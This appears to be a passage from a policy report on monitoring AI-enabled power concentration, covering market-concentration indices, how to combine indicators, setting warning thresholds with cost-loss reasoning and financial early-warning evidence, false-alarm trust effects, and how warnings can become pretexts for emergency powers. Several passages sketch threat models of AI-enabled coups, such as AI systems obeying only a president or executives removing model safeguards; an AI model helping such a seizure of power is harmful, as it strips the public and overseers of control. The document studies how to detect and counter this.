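US competition authorities already use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. If four AI developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal firms would give 2,500 and a single firm 10,000. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83%, which alone would contribute 6,889 points.

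The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use the HHI to review mergers and regard a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger would substantially lessen competition if it would raise the HHI by more than 100 points and either leave the market above 1,800 points or give the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

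A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. If the two smallest of the four developers merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400, and the presumption would apply.

The HHI formula has been more stable than its thresholds. The agencies used thresholds of 1,800 and 100 points from 1982. The 2010 guidelines raised these to 2,500 and 200, and the 2023 guidelines returned them to 1,800 and 100 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). If two of six equal firms merged, the HHI would rise from 1,667 to 2,222. The agencies would presume harm under the 2023 guidelines but would not have under the 2010 guidelines. In *Merger Guidelines* (2025), Ferguson, the new FTC chairman, told staff that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. The Department of Justice confirmed this, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025).

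The HHI is useful to a power monitor because anyone using the same market share data will get the same result, and because regulators have long experience with it. It may also capture some political influence. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (Conversable Economist, 2025) mentions the argument that large firms and their rich owners are politically dangerous because they can influence government. But the HHI describes one market at a time. A conglomerate with 10% of each of ten markets adds only 100 points to each market's HHI, even if it can afford more lobbyists than any of its competitors.

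The HHI also misses most of what matters about political control. If a president gained the power to command all four developers through threats, their market shares would not change and the HHI would stay at 3,000. Counting them as one firm would raise it to 10,000. Splitting the largest developer into two equal companies would lower the HHI to 2,200, even if the president commanded both halves. A chief executive could take control from a company's board without changing the index. A model that only the company's staff can use has no sales, so it has no market share. And the smallest developer, which contributes just 100 points, might run the army's command software.

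### Four ways to report several dangers

Since no single formula covers all this, a host has to decide how to report several indicators together. It could publish a single index or a dashboard, count how many indicators have passed a threshold, or base the overall rating on the worst dimension. The table adds two countries to the example and uses an illustrative threshold of 70.

| Country | Scores on the four dangers | Arithmetic mean | Number above 70 | Worst score |
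|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 95, 35, 35, 35 | 50 | 1 | 95 |
| C | 68, 68, 68, 68 | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| D | 72, 72, 20, 20 | 46 | 2 | 72 |

A single index works best for showing a long-term trend to people who will remember only one number, if its parts usually move together. The World Justice Project, which compares the rule of law across countries, used to publish only separate scores. According to training slides from the Joint Research Centre, its 2012 audit found that an overall index would capture 81% of the variation in the main factors, and the project has calculated one since 2014. A single index fails in country B, where one danger has become much worse than the others. Before an AI-enabled coup, for example, control of the army's systems might change hands while markets and newspapers carried on as usual.

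A dashboard keeps country B's 95 visible. It suits a parliamentary committee or an auditor who has to decide what to investigate, and people who disagree about weights can still use the same data. It works badly for readers who have little time or who want the data to support a particular answer. If the dashboard had 40 indicators, the 95 might be on the third page, and the president's spokesman could truthfully say that most of the readings were low.

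Counting breached thresholds works best when each breach means something by itself, for example that one person can command the army's AI, or that no court can inspect it. The host can count such facts without putting them on a common scale. But a score of 71 adds as much to the count as a score of 95, so country D looks worse than country B. The count also gives no warning about country C, which is just below the threshold on every indicator.

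The Global Index on Responsible AI shows how a count can also be too weak. The index reduces a country's score by 4% for one documented government deployment of AI with unacceptable risks and by 10% for four or more, so a fifth deployment doesn't lower the score further. Adeleke and colleagues intend the penalty to stop good results elsewhere from fully offsetting misuse. Yet a country that would otherwise score 60 still scores 54 after four such deployments, ahead of a country that scores 50 with none.

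If any one danger could be enough for someone to seize power, the overall rating should be the score of the worst dimension. This rule puts country B first, and good scores on other dimensions cannot offset the worst one. But the rule ignores every score except the worst, so country B would still get 95 if its other three scores rose from 35 to 90. A mistake in one indicator, such as a wrong date, could also determine a country's rating.

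A host can publish more than one of these. The SDG Index and Dashboards, which tracks countries' progress towards the United Nations' development goals, has both an overall score and separate readings. *Behind the numbers* (Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker) argues that an index gives a big-picture view and can start a public debate. For power concentration, the best default is probably a dashboard that puts the worst reliable reading at the top and the second-worst beside it. This would distinguish country B from a country with several extreme dangers. The dashboard could show averages further down for groups of indicators that usually move together.

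### Testing whether the choices matter

Designers who publish an index can check how much it depends on their choices. In an uncertainty analysis, they recalculate the index with other reasonable data, scales, weights and formulas to see how much the results change. They use sensitivity analysis to find which of those choices affect the results most.

An independent audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI did this with 47 versions of the calculation. Norway stayed first throughout the published range of results. China, which ranks 42nd, could rank anywhere from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, which ranks 77th, could rank anywhere from 48th to 79th. Replacing arithmetic means with geometric means changed the rankings most, particularly when combined with equal weights, because many countries have zeros or very uneven scores.

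However, the published ranges include only versions that use arithmetic means, and they leave out each country's highest and lowest ranks. Adeleke and colleagues did this to stay close to the index's own method, but it excludes the choice with the largest effect. A power monitor should show the full range, especially if it might issue a warning when a country moves a few places.

A test of a different index gave more stable results. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) studied 409 laws, proposals and policies on misinformation and related harms. Their Composite Power Index gives an instrument 1 point for coverage, 1 for a power to require corrections, 2 for a power to require removal of content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. When they counted each item equally instead, African and Asia-Pacific countries still had the highest average scores, and the group made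 up of Western Europe and other countries still had the lowest.

Individual scores can change more than regional averages, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if two laws have the same coverage, one may allow only imprisonment while the other allows orders to correct and remove content. With the severity weights, imprisonment adds 5 points and the two orders add 3 in total. With equal weights, imprisonment adds 1 and the orders add 2, so the ranking reverses. The test therefore supports comparing regions on this index much more than it supports claiming that one country's law is harsher than another's.

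### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

Even if every ranking had stayed the same, the test would not have shown that the index measures how much power governments have in practice over what people say. Both versions use the same information about the same legal instruments, so they share the same omissions. The dataset excludes defamation and national security laws unless they contain specific provisions on misinformation, so a government that jailed its critics under an ordinary defamation law would get no points for it under any weighting. A government could also score highly for a severe law that it never used. Abbas and colleagues stress that enforcement can differ substantially from the written law.

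They also compared each country's highest score with Freedom House's measure of political freedom. Freer countries tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.35, so differences in freedom account for about 12% of the variation in scores. This would be a serious problem for someone who used the index to measure repression, though it is not necessarily a fault in an index of formal legal powers. Someone making that mistake would not have discovered it by changing the weights.

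An index of AI power concentration could easily have the same problem. Suppose its designers combined each company's revenue, chips and number of users. Large companies tend to have more of all three, so almost any weights would give a similar ranking. The index would therefore pass a sensitivity test even though it measured the size of companies instead of their leaders' power.

The OECD's handbook says a robustness test is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index. It advises designers to consider what concept their indicators would measure well, and whether that concept is useful. One way to do this is to invent cases in which the right answer is clear. For example, designers could describe two companies that are identical except that in one, the chief executive alone can remove the safeguards from the best internal model. If both get the same score, the designers need another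 indicator, because no change to the weights will separate them.

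## Where to set a threshold: false alarms and missed warnings

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. The right level depends on how common the danger is, how burdensome the response is and how much harm the response can prevent.

### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

The hit rate is the share of real dangers that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A perfect monitor would have a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, while one that issued warnings at random would have equal rates. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) explains that moving the threshold traces a curve between never warning, where both rates are 0%, and always warning, where both are 100%. Statisticians call this the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

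Suppose a monitor gives every country a danger score from 0 to 100 each year. Suppose also that AI power concentration is under way in 100 (1%) of 10,000 country-years (about 50 years of monitoring 200 countries). The table shows how three thresholds might perform.

| Score that triggers a warning | Real dangers caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 harmless country-years | Share of warnings that are right |
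|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 90 | 2,970 | 2.9% |
| 70 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 85 | 40 | 99 | 28.8% |

With a threshold of 70, the monitor flags 80% of dangerous country-years and 10% of harmless ones. Most of its warnings are still false, because harmless country-years outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. In 10,000 country-years, it issues 1,070 warnings, of which only 80 are correct.

The host has to be careful with the term "false alarm rate." *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses it for the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong. By that definition this monitor's rate is 92.5%, and a legislator who had read about a rate of 10% would reasonably feel misled.

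### Requiring a second signal

The host could wait for two signals before it warns. If each has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent, both will flag 64% of real dangers (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of harmless cases (0.1 × 0.1). With 100 real dangers and 9,900 harmless cases, that gives 64 correct warnings and 99 false alarms, so about 39% of warnings are right. The monitor misses 36% of real dangers instead of 20%, but this is still better than raising the threshold on one signal to 85, which gives the same 99 false alarms and catches only 40 dangers.

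Signals from shared sources are not independent. Suppose one signal comes from a government's register of AI contracts and the other from press reports that rely mostly on that register. A mistake in the register would set off both. If the press signal also flagged 60% of the countries that the register had wrongly flagged and 95% of those it had rightly flagged, requiring both signals would produce 76 correct warnings and 594 false alarms. Only about 11% of warnings would be right, hardly better than with one signal.

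Two signals can also share a cause. A war might lead a government both to automate its army and to publish less, without anyone planning to seize power. Designers can check for this by counting how often both signals go off in countries that later turn out to be harmless. If both go off much more than 1% of the time, the second signal adds less than it appears to.

Ruling out the safest cases first can also raise the share of alarms that are correct. *Safety from Currency Crashes* (2000) looks for conditions under which a currency is unlikely to collapse. A monitor could likewise set aside countries where AI has no role yet in the army, the police or approving public spending. If this removed 8,000 of the 10,000 country-years, including only five of the dangerous ones, about 29% of the single signal's alarms would be correct, assuming it worked as well on the harder cases that remained.

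### When a warning justifies acting

A warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. Roulston and Smith show this with Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, so a response costs $60. A wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The villagers should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%, even though up to 90% of the boy's warnings might then be false.

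The fable assumes that the villagers always save the sheep. A response to power concentration might fail, so the calculation should use only the loss that acting would prevent. Call that D, the cost of acting C, and the probability that the danger is present p. Acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, and saves D with probability p. On average it is worthwhile when pD is greater than C, which means when

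p > C / D.

For the single signal, where p is 7.5%, a response is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss at least 13.4 times its cost. An audit might easily meet that test, but closing a company might not.

D also shrinks as time passes. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models how intelligence analysts should warn their superiors, and counts an alert as missed if it comes too late for anyone to prepare. Waiting for a second signal makes a warning more reliable, but the warning may be worth nothing if the president's AI systems take over the army in the meantime.

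### A ladder of responses

C and D differ between responses, so no single threshold is right for all of them. The table uses invented figures for a seizure of power that would do 1,000 units of harm. Each row shows the extra cost of adding that response to those above it, and how much more loss it would prevent, on average, if the danger were real.

| Response | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented | Worth adding when the probability is above |
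|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the company or ministry questions | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Send in independent auditors | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Restrict use of the AI system for 60 days | 60 | 300 | 20% |
| Suspend the organisation's AI work | 240 | 300 | 80% |

One signal, at 7.5%, justifies questions and an audit. Two independent signals, at 39%, also justify the temporary restriction. Neither comes close to justifying a suspension.

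The table compares each step with the one before it because comparing only with doing nothing can favor too strong a response. All four responses together cost 305 units and prevent 900, so they are better than doing nothing above 34%. Someone who made only that comparison would approve a suspension at 39%, even though stopping at the temporary restriction would leave society better off by about 123 units on average.

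The first steps also improve the evidence for deciding on later ones. Suppose auditors, using evidence the original signal did not draw on, would confirm a real danger 80% of the time and wrongly report one in 5% of cases where there is none. If they reported a danger after a single warning, the probability that it was real would rise from 7.5% to about 56%. That is a good reason to start with reversible steps, which leave time to learn more before taking drastic ones.

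Bank regulation offers an example of a graduated response. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, designed a buffer of extra capital that banks build up when lending grows too fast. Under the Committee's guide, described in *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025), regulators measure how far the ratio of credit to GDP is above its long-run trend. The buffer is zero below a gap of 2 percentage points, then rises in a straight line to 2.5% of banks' risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points, so a gap of 6 points means a buffer of 1.25%. A small measurement error therefore changes the response only slightly, whereas with a single cutoff it could trigger or prevent the entire response.

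Döme and Sigmund estimate that European banks would have built up nearly €290 billion in capital by following this guide before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, more than the roughly €240 billion that EU governments later spent on supporting financial institutions. This is encouraging, but it makes the guide look better than it is, because the Committee wrote the guide after the crisis, and spare capital in one country's banks would not automatically have covered losses in another's. Döme and Sigmund also find that European authorities do not follow the guide when they set the buffer.

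The pandemic showed a weakness in waiting for an indicator before acting. When it hit in 2020, most EU countries had a countercyclical capital buffer at or near zero because credit had not been growing excessively. The ECB/ESRB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025) reports that regulators freed €140 billion of bank capital in the euro area, of which only €12 billion came from this buffer. Seventeen countries in the European Economic Area now have banks build the buffer in normal times, usually to between 0.5% and 2%, and can release it in a crisis.

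The ladder leads to the same conclusion for AI. Asking questions is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 0.5%, and in this example it is 1%, so every company and ministry should have to answer them every year, even if no warning has been triggered. The same may be true of other precautions that impose little burden, such as requiring two people to approve the removal of a model's safeguards. Thresholds are then needed only for more burdensome responses.

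### How financial researchers set thresholds

Economists have spent decades trying to predict financial crises, which are rare but have happened often enough to test a method. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading indicators of currency crises* proposes watching a set of indicators, each with its own threshold. Crossing a threshold signals that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months.

They chose each threshold to minimise the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. Kaminsky and Reinhart also used this ratio in later work. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is no better than chance. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) recalculated the ratios for 23 countries. The best indicator was the exchange rate's deviation from its trend, at 0.25. Share prices scored 1.59, which means they signalled more often before calm periods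 than before crises.

Choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio can mean missing most dangers. In the first table above, the ratio is 0.33 for a threshold of 55, 0.125 for 70 and 0.025 for 85, but the threshold of 85 misses 60 of the 100 dangers. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) note in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* that when crises are rare, minimising the ratio tends to produce thresholds that miss a large share of them.

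Berg and Pattillo also tested whether the method would have predicted crises its designers had not seen. Using only data available before the Asian financial crisis of 1997, they combined the indicators into a probability of crisis. With a cutoff of 50%, the method flagged 5 of the 122 monthly observations that came before a crisis. With a cutoff of 25%, it flagged 31 of them, but 52 of its 83 alarms were false. A crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm, so the method was only slightly better than guessing.

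Those results came from an unusually turbulent period, when 27% of observations preceded a crisis. If a monitor of power concentration had the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, but the danger were present in only 1% of cases, fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

In *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, Alessi and Detken (2009) made the policymaker's preferences explicit. They define the loss from using an indicator as

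L = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (false-alarm rate),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on missed crises. An indicator is useful only to the extent that its loss is smaller than that of the better of two crude policies, which are never reacting and always reacting.

They tested 89 indicators on costly booms in asset prices in 18 rich countries. With equal weights, the best was a global measure of private credit relative to its trend, which caught 82% of the quarters before such booms and had a false-alarm rate of 32%. Its loss was 0.25, half that of either crude policy. When θ was 0.8, so that missing a crisis mattered four times as much as a false alarm, the best indicator reduced the loss only from 0.20 to 0.13, while flagging 63% of harmless quarters. People who fear a permanent loss of power would probably choose an even higher θ. For them, an indicator is little better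 than always taking precautions, which is another reason to favour low-burden precautions that need no trigger.

This loss function compares rates, so it doesn't account for how rare crises are. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) uses a version that does, and the difference is large in the example of 10,000 country-years. A monitor that never warned would make 100 errors, all missed dangers. A monitor with a threshold of 70 would miss 20 dangers and raise 990 false alarms, for a total of 1,010 errors. It would be worse than having no monitor unless a missed danger were more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

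Sarlin and von Schweinitz criticise choosing thresholds by their performance on past data. Each new crisis changes the best threshold, so a country can trigger a warning when nothing in the country has changed. Thresholds chosen this way also fit chance features of past data and tend to do worse on new cases. They would instead fix the threshold beforehand, from preferences alone. Someone who considers a missed crisis four times as bad as a false alarm should act above a probability of 20%, whatever the data look like. In their simulations and in two reconstructed crisis models, this gave stable thresholds and, on average, better predictions. Their approach amounts to the cost–loss rule, and it suits AI power concentration because people can debate how bad each error would be before there are any cases to learn from.

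Financial warning systems have had a mixed record in practice. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) began tracking several models of currency crises in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) found that one long-horizon model had forecast crises better than guesswork, rating agencies or private analysts. The evidence on a second was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did badly.

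### Setting thresholds without past cases

The cost–loss rule needs a probability, and nobody can calculate one for AI power concentration from experience. Alessi and Detken had 24 costly booms to learn from, but even they could not choose their thresholds strictly as a policymaker would have at the time, because that would have required at least one earlier boom in each country.

Having a few past cases doesn't help much either. *ASRI* (2026), an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets, draws on four past crises. A threshold of 50 gives warning of three of them but produces 109 days of false alarms. A threshold of 70 reduces the false alarms to seven days but catches only two crises. The case for the lower threshold therefore rests on one event, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

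A period without any seizures of power is weak evidence of how often they happen. If a monitor watched 27 countries for three years and saw none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would still be 3.6% per country per year. Davidson's guess of a 10% risk for the United States over 30 years is about 0.35% a year if the risk is spread evenly, although he expects much of it to fall within a few years. At a rate of 0.35%, only 2.7% of warnings from the single signal would be right, which justifies only questions on the illustrative ladder. About 23% would be right at a rate of 3.6%, enough to justify a temporary restriction. The host should therefore publish the base rate it assumes and show how the recommended response changes with it.

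The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the missed-warning rate. A host can run its monitor on companies and ministries that auditors have examined closely and found harmless, and count how many it flags. This gives a reasonable estimate, though the auditors could also miss a secret loyalty. Estimating the missed-warning rate requires cases where the danger was real. Ordinary coups and past attempts by elected leaders to escape their constraints can serve as substitutes, but the indicators that preceded them may not precede a power grab in which AI replaces the soldiers and officials who used to be needed.

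The cost–loss rule is also less suitable when a loss of power would be permanent, because it minimises the average loss. Stephenson gives the example of a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the damage. For a typical forecasting system, a false-alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss over a month. Someone who wants to avoid an exceptionally bad month should accept a rate of 23%, which raises the hit rate on his curve from about 47% to about 75%. The same reasoning supports lower thresholds for irreversible dangers, but it does not establish how much lower, because his losses add up over repeated events and a regime would become entrenched only once.

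Treating the loss as infinite would be a mistake, because C/D would then be zero for every response, and following the rule would mean suspending every AI company today. Drastic responses can also do permanent damage, for example by giving a government emergency powers that it never gives up. Irreversibility clearly supports acting early only with steps that people can undo.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm in the record. Suppose a monitor reports that one official now approves all of a ministry's contracts, and parliament restores the old rule of three signatures. No seizure of power follows, so the minister can say that the danger was imaginary. According to Alessi and Detken, central bankers who prevent a crisis face the same problem, because they may be criticized for excessive caution and cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Berg and Pattillo add that a warning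 system may stop working once it is public, because governments and investors react to its signals.

The opposite error is to excuse every false alarm. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* assumes that a crisis will come eventually, so no alert in its model is false, "only premature". If a dashboard's host reasoned this way about AI, nobody could show that its alerts were wrong or hold it to account for them.

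A better approach is to warn about conditions that an auditor can check, such as whether one person acting alone can command a ministry's AI systems or remove a model's safeguards. The auditor can then determine whether a warning is correct without waiting to see what happens later. Such conditions are also much more common than seizures of power, so the host would soon have cases from which to estimate its hit rate. The host would still have to argue separately that the conditions are dangerous.

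### Do false alarms destroy trust?

The arguments so far mostly favour low thresholds, and some economists favour them in finance too. Central Banking's *Bar should be lowered for early warnings on currency crises* reports that the IMF economist Fabio Comelli wanted warning systems to flag more crises even if false alarms increased. The main objection is that after repeated false alarms people may ignore a real one, as the villagers do in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf.

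A monitor using the single signal to track 27 countries would issue about three warnings a year, and roughly one every five years would be right. Officials would probably see about a dozen false alarms before the first real danger, and might well have stopped reading the warnings by then.

Roulston and Smith calculate how people's reactions to warnings change the best threshold. They assume that the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster warns, so a threshold of 10% gets a 10% response. If acting costs almost nothing and all probabilities are equally common, under the ordinary rule the forecaster would warn at almost any risk. Taking people's reactions into account raises the best threshold to 1/√3, or about 58%. This is close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather.

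The result strongly supports high thresholds only if confident forecasts are common. When Roulston and Smith assume that such forecasts are rare and that people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average loss by less than 5%, because the forecaster is almost never sure enough to warn. A monitor of power concentration would probably be in the same position, so raising its threshold would remove most of its chances to warn and make people only slightly more likely to act on the warnings that remained.

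The evidence that people react this way comes mainly from tornadoes. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study based on four surveys of residents in the Southeast. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter noted in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that earlier research had found little evidence that false alarms make people less likely to respond. They compared areas of the country and found that tornadoes killed and injured significantly more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Areas differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive evidence of a cry-wolf effect, and later research has been mixed.

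PreventionWeb reports that in an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn at the University of Washington, false alarms made participants less willing to follow weather warnings. The same experiment found that warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) adds that an agency can reduce scepticism by being open.

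Political warnings could lose trust faster than weather warnings, because a company or minister named in a false alarm has both a reason and the means to attack the dashboard's host. But the main audience would be a few hundred legislators, regulators and auditors whose job is to deal with uncertain evidence, and they can learn what a 7.5% warning means more easily than the general public can.

The cry-wolf effect is therefore a good reason to keep the strongest words for the strongest evidence, but not to stay silent below 58%. The host could tell a parliamentary committee that about one in 13 warnings of this kind is likely to be right, which is enough to justify an audit and nothing more. An audit that finds nothing would then be the expected result, not a sign that the warning was a mistake. Calling the same reading an "AI coup alert" would lose trust that the host might need later.

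The host can also limit the damage by deciding beforehand how many false alarms it can accept. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) does this for rare events in financial markets. Its model caught 11.5% of events with a limit of half a false alert per security per year, 24.1% with a limit of one, and 42.5% with a limit of two. The thresholds came from earlier data, so the actual rates of false alerts differed somewhat from these limits, at 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64. A monitor with enough auditors for ten investigations a year could set its threshold the same way, and publish each year how many of the ten had found anything.

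## When a warning becomes a pretext

A warning becomes a pretext when someone raises or exploits it to gain power that the danger does not require them to have. A false alarm is an honest mistake if the people who raise it believe the evidence and ask only for what the danger would require. The danger behind a pretext may be real. When part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used the attempt to jail critics and strengthen his own office. Better indicators can reduce false alarms, but a government or company could use even a perfectly accurate warning as an excuse to take control.

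Motives are hard to prove, so it makes more sense to look at the response. Powers that have little to do with the danger, or that outlast it, suggest a pretext. From 2015 Hungary's government ruled under a series of emergencies over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, these emergencies often gave the government far-reaching authority unrelated to the crisis.

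### How a monitor could backfire

The argument that a monitor could make matters worse has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A warning gives someone grounds for exceptional measures.
2. Someone has to carry those measures out.
3. That person or institution may be the one to fear.
4. A monitor can therefore speed up the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

A warning need not justify exceptional measures. Questions and audits are ordinary responses, and the host can publish a list with each reading of the responses that the reading does not justify. Designers can do more about this premise than about the others, although they cannot stop a president from citing a reading to justify something the host has ruled out.

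The executive branch usually carries out forceful measures, because it commands the police and the army. But many useful responses don't require anyone to take control of an AI system. A court can order a ministry to restore an old approval rule, and a company's board can revoke an executive's private access to a model.

The people who respond to a warning could plausibly be the ones to fear. Forethought considers the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and they are also well placed to carry out emergency measures involving AI. This concern does not apply when responders cannot use what the measure provides, as when a judge orders an audit but does not get to run the model. If the warning is about the president, the president is more likely to ignore it than to use it as a pretext.

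Even if all three premises hold, the monitor does harm only if its warnings change the outcome. Leaders who want a pretext can usually find one without a dashboard, but an independent reading could persuade legislators who would not have believed the president alone. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* compares emergency provisions in democracies since 1816 and finds that stronger powers give leaders an incentive to foment international conflict. To separate cause from effect, it uses the specificity of each constitution to predict the strength of its emergency powers, which works only if specificity does not affect conflict in some other way. If the finding carries over to AI, attaching drastic powers to a threshold would give someone a reason to make sure a reading crosses it.

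The cost–loss rule from the previous section can include this risk. If q is the probability that the responder abuses a measure and H is the harm that the abuse would do, then the measure is worthwhile when

p > (C + qH) / D.

On the illustrative ladder, restricting an AI system for 60 days did 60 units of harm and prevented 300 if the danger was real, so it was worthwhile above a 20% probability of danger. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the government uses the restriction to seize power, which would do 1,000 units of harm. The threshold rises to 160/300, or 53%, so the 39% probability implied by two independent signals no longer justifies the restriction. If safeguards cut the chance of abuse to 2%, the threshold falls to 27% and the restriction is worthwhile again. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a host should know who will respond before choosing a threshold.

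### Democracies under states of emergency

The best evidence on what leaders do with exceptional powers comes from states of emergency, which let a government bypass some of its normal limits. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) reports an analysis that matched records of emergencies with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which draws on the judgements of more than 3,000 experts. The analysis also accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. When such a decline coincided with an emergency, democracy eventually collapsed 86%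 of the time, though that percentage is based on only some of the 54 cases.

The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of eroding in a given year, an emergency would raise that chance to 3.5%, so most emergencies would still pass without erosion. The estimate depends on how the analysis is done. An earlier edition, Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of democracies and the same years but put the increase at 59%.

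The main doubt about the result is that states of emergency may be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause, since leaders who are already dismantling a democracy may declare more of them. Turkey fits this pattern. *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding* (Tortolini, 2026) dates the start of Turkey's democratic decline to 2011, five years before the state of emergency that accelerated it.

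*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways a violent crisis could harm democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. By analogy, a warning about AI companies might lead to a permanent surveillance agency without anyone declaring an emergency. Safeguards should therefore apply to any exceptional measure, whatever the government calls it.

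Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* compares types of emergency in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those over man-made domestic events were. Because leaders do not cause natural disasters, this suggests that emergency powers alone are not usually enough to erode an established democracy. That is only partly reassuring for people monitoring AI power concentration, because it is man-made. People would dispute whether it was happening, and the leader asking for new powers might have helped to cause it.

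*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful because governments had broken their own emergency rules. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocratic governments than democratic ones.

### Turkey and South Korea

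Erdoğan declared Turkey's emergency to "root out the virus" behind the coup attempt. The constitution let him issue decrees with the force of law on matters the emergency required. Good Authority reports that his government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. While the emergency restricted political activity, Turkey adopted a new constitution that replaced its parliamentary system with a presidential one. The emergency ended in 2018, but Erdoğan kept wide powers to govern by decree. An expiry date would not have reversed the move to a presidential system, because by then it was part of the constitution.

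South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024, saying he was protecting the constitutional order from anti-state forces. His government banned political activity and told the army to seize the National Assembly and election commission buildings. The attempt failed that night, and Yoon later lost office. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes the failure to the public's rapid mobilisation, the work of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. An army of AI systems that obeyed only the president would not have shown that hesitation.

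### When governments and companies cite each other

A government can use a warning about corporate concentration to justify taking control of AI companies, and a company can use a warning about government abuse to escape oversight. One test is to assume that the warning is false, then ask who would have more power over AI after the response and whether anyone could take that power back. This tests only the response, and the warning itself should be judged on the evidence, because someone who stands to gain from it may still be right.

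Politicians and commentators are already arguing for public ownership of AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that technology as dangerous as AI cannot be left to oligarchs. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, according to *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). President Trump has said that the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He has mainly presented the idea as a way to share AI's profits with the public. A published warning that a few executives had escaped all control would strengthen the case for public ownership.

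Suppose the government responded to such a warning by buying controlling stakes in four competing developers. If the warning were false, power that had been spread among four companies would belong to whoever controlled the executive branch, and a later president would inherit it.

The R Street Institute opposes outright ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing, and prefers broad-based taxes or rules that apply to everyone. The test separates these options more sharply. A controlling stake fails it, while a tax on profits raises money without giving officials control of a model. A small stake without votes lies in between, because it gives the government a financial reason to protect the company from competitors. OpenAI has reportedly offered a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

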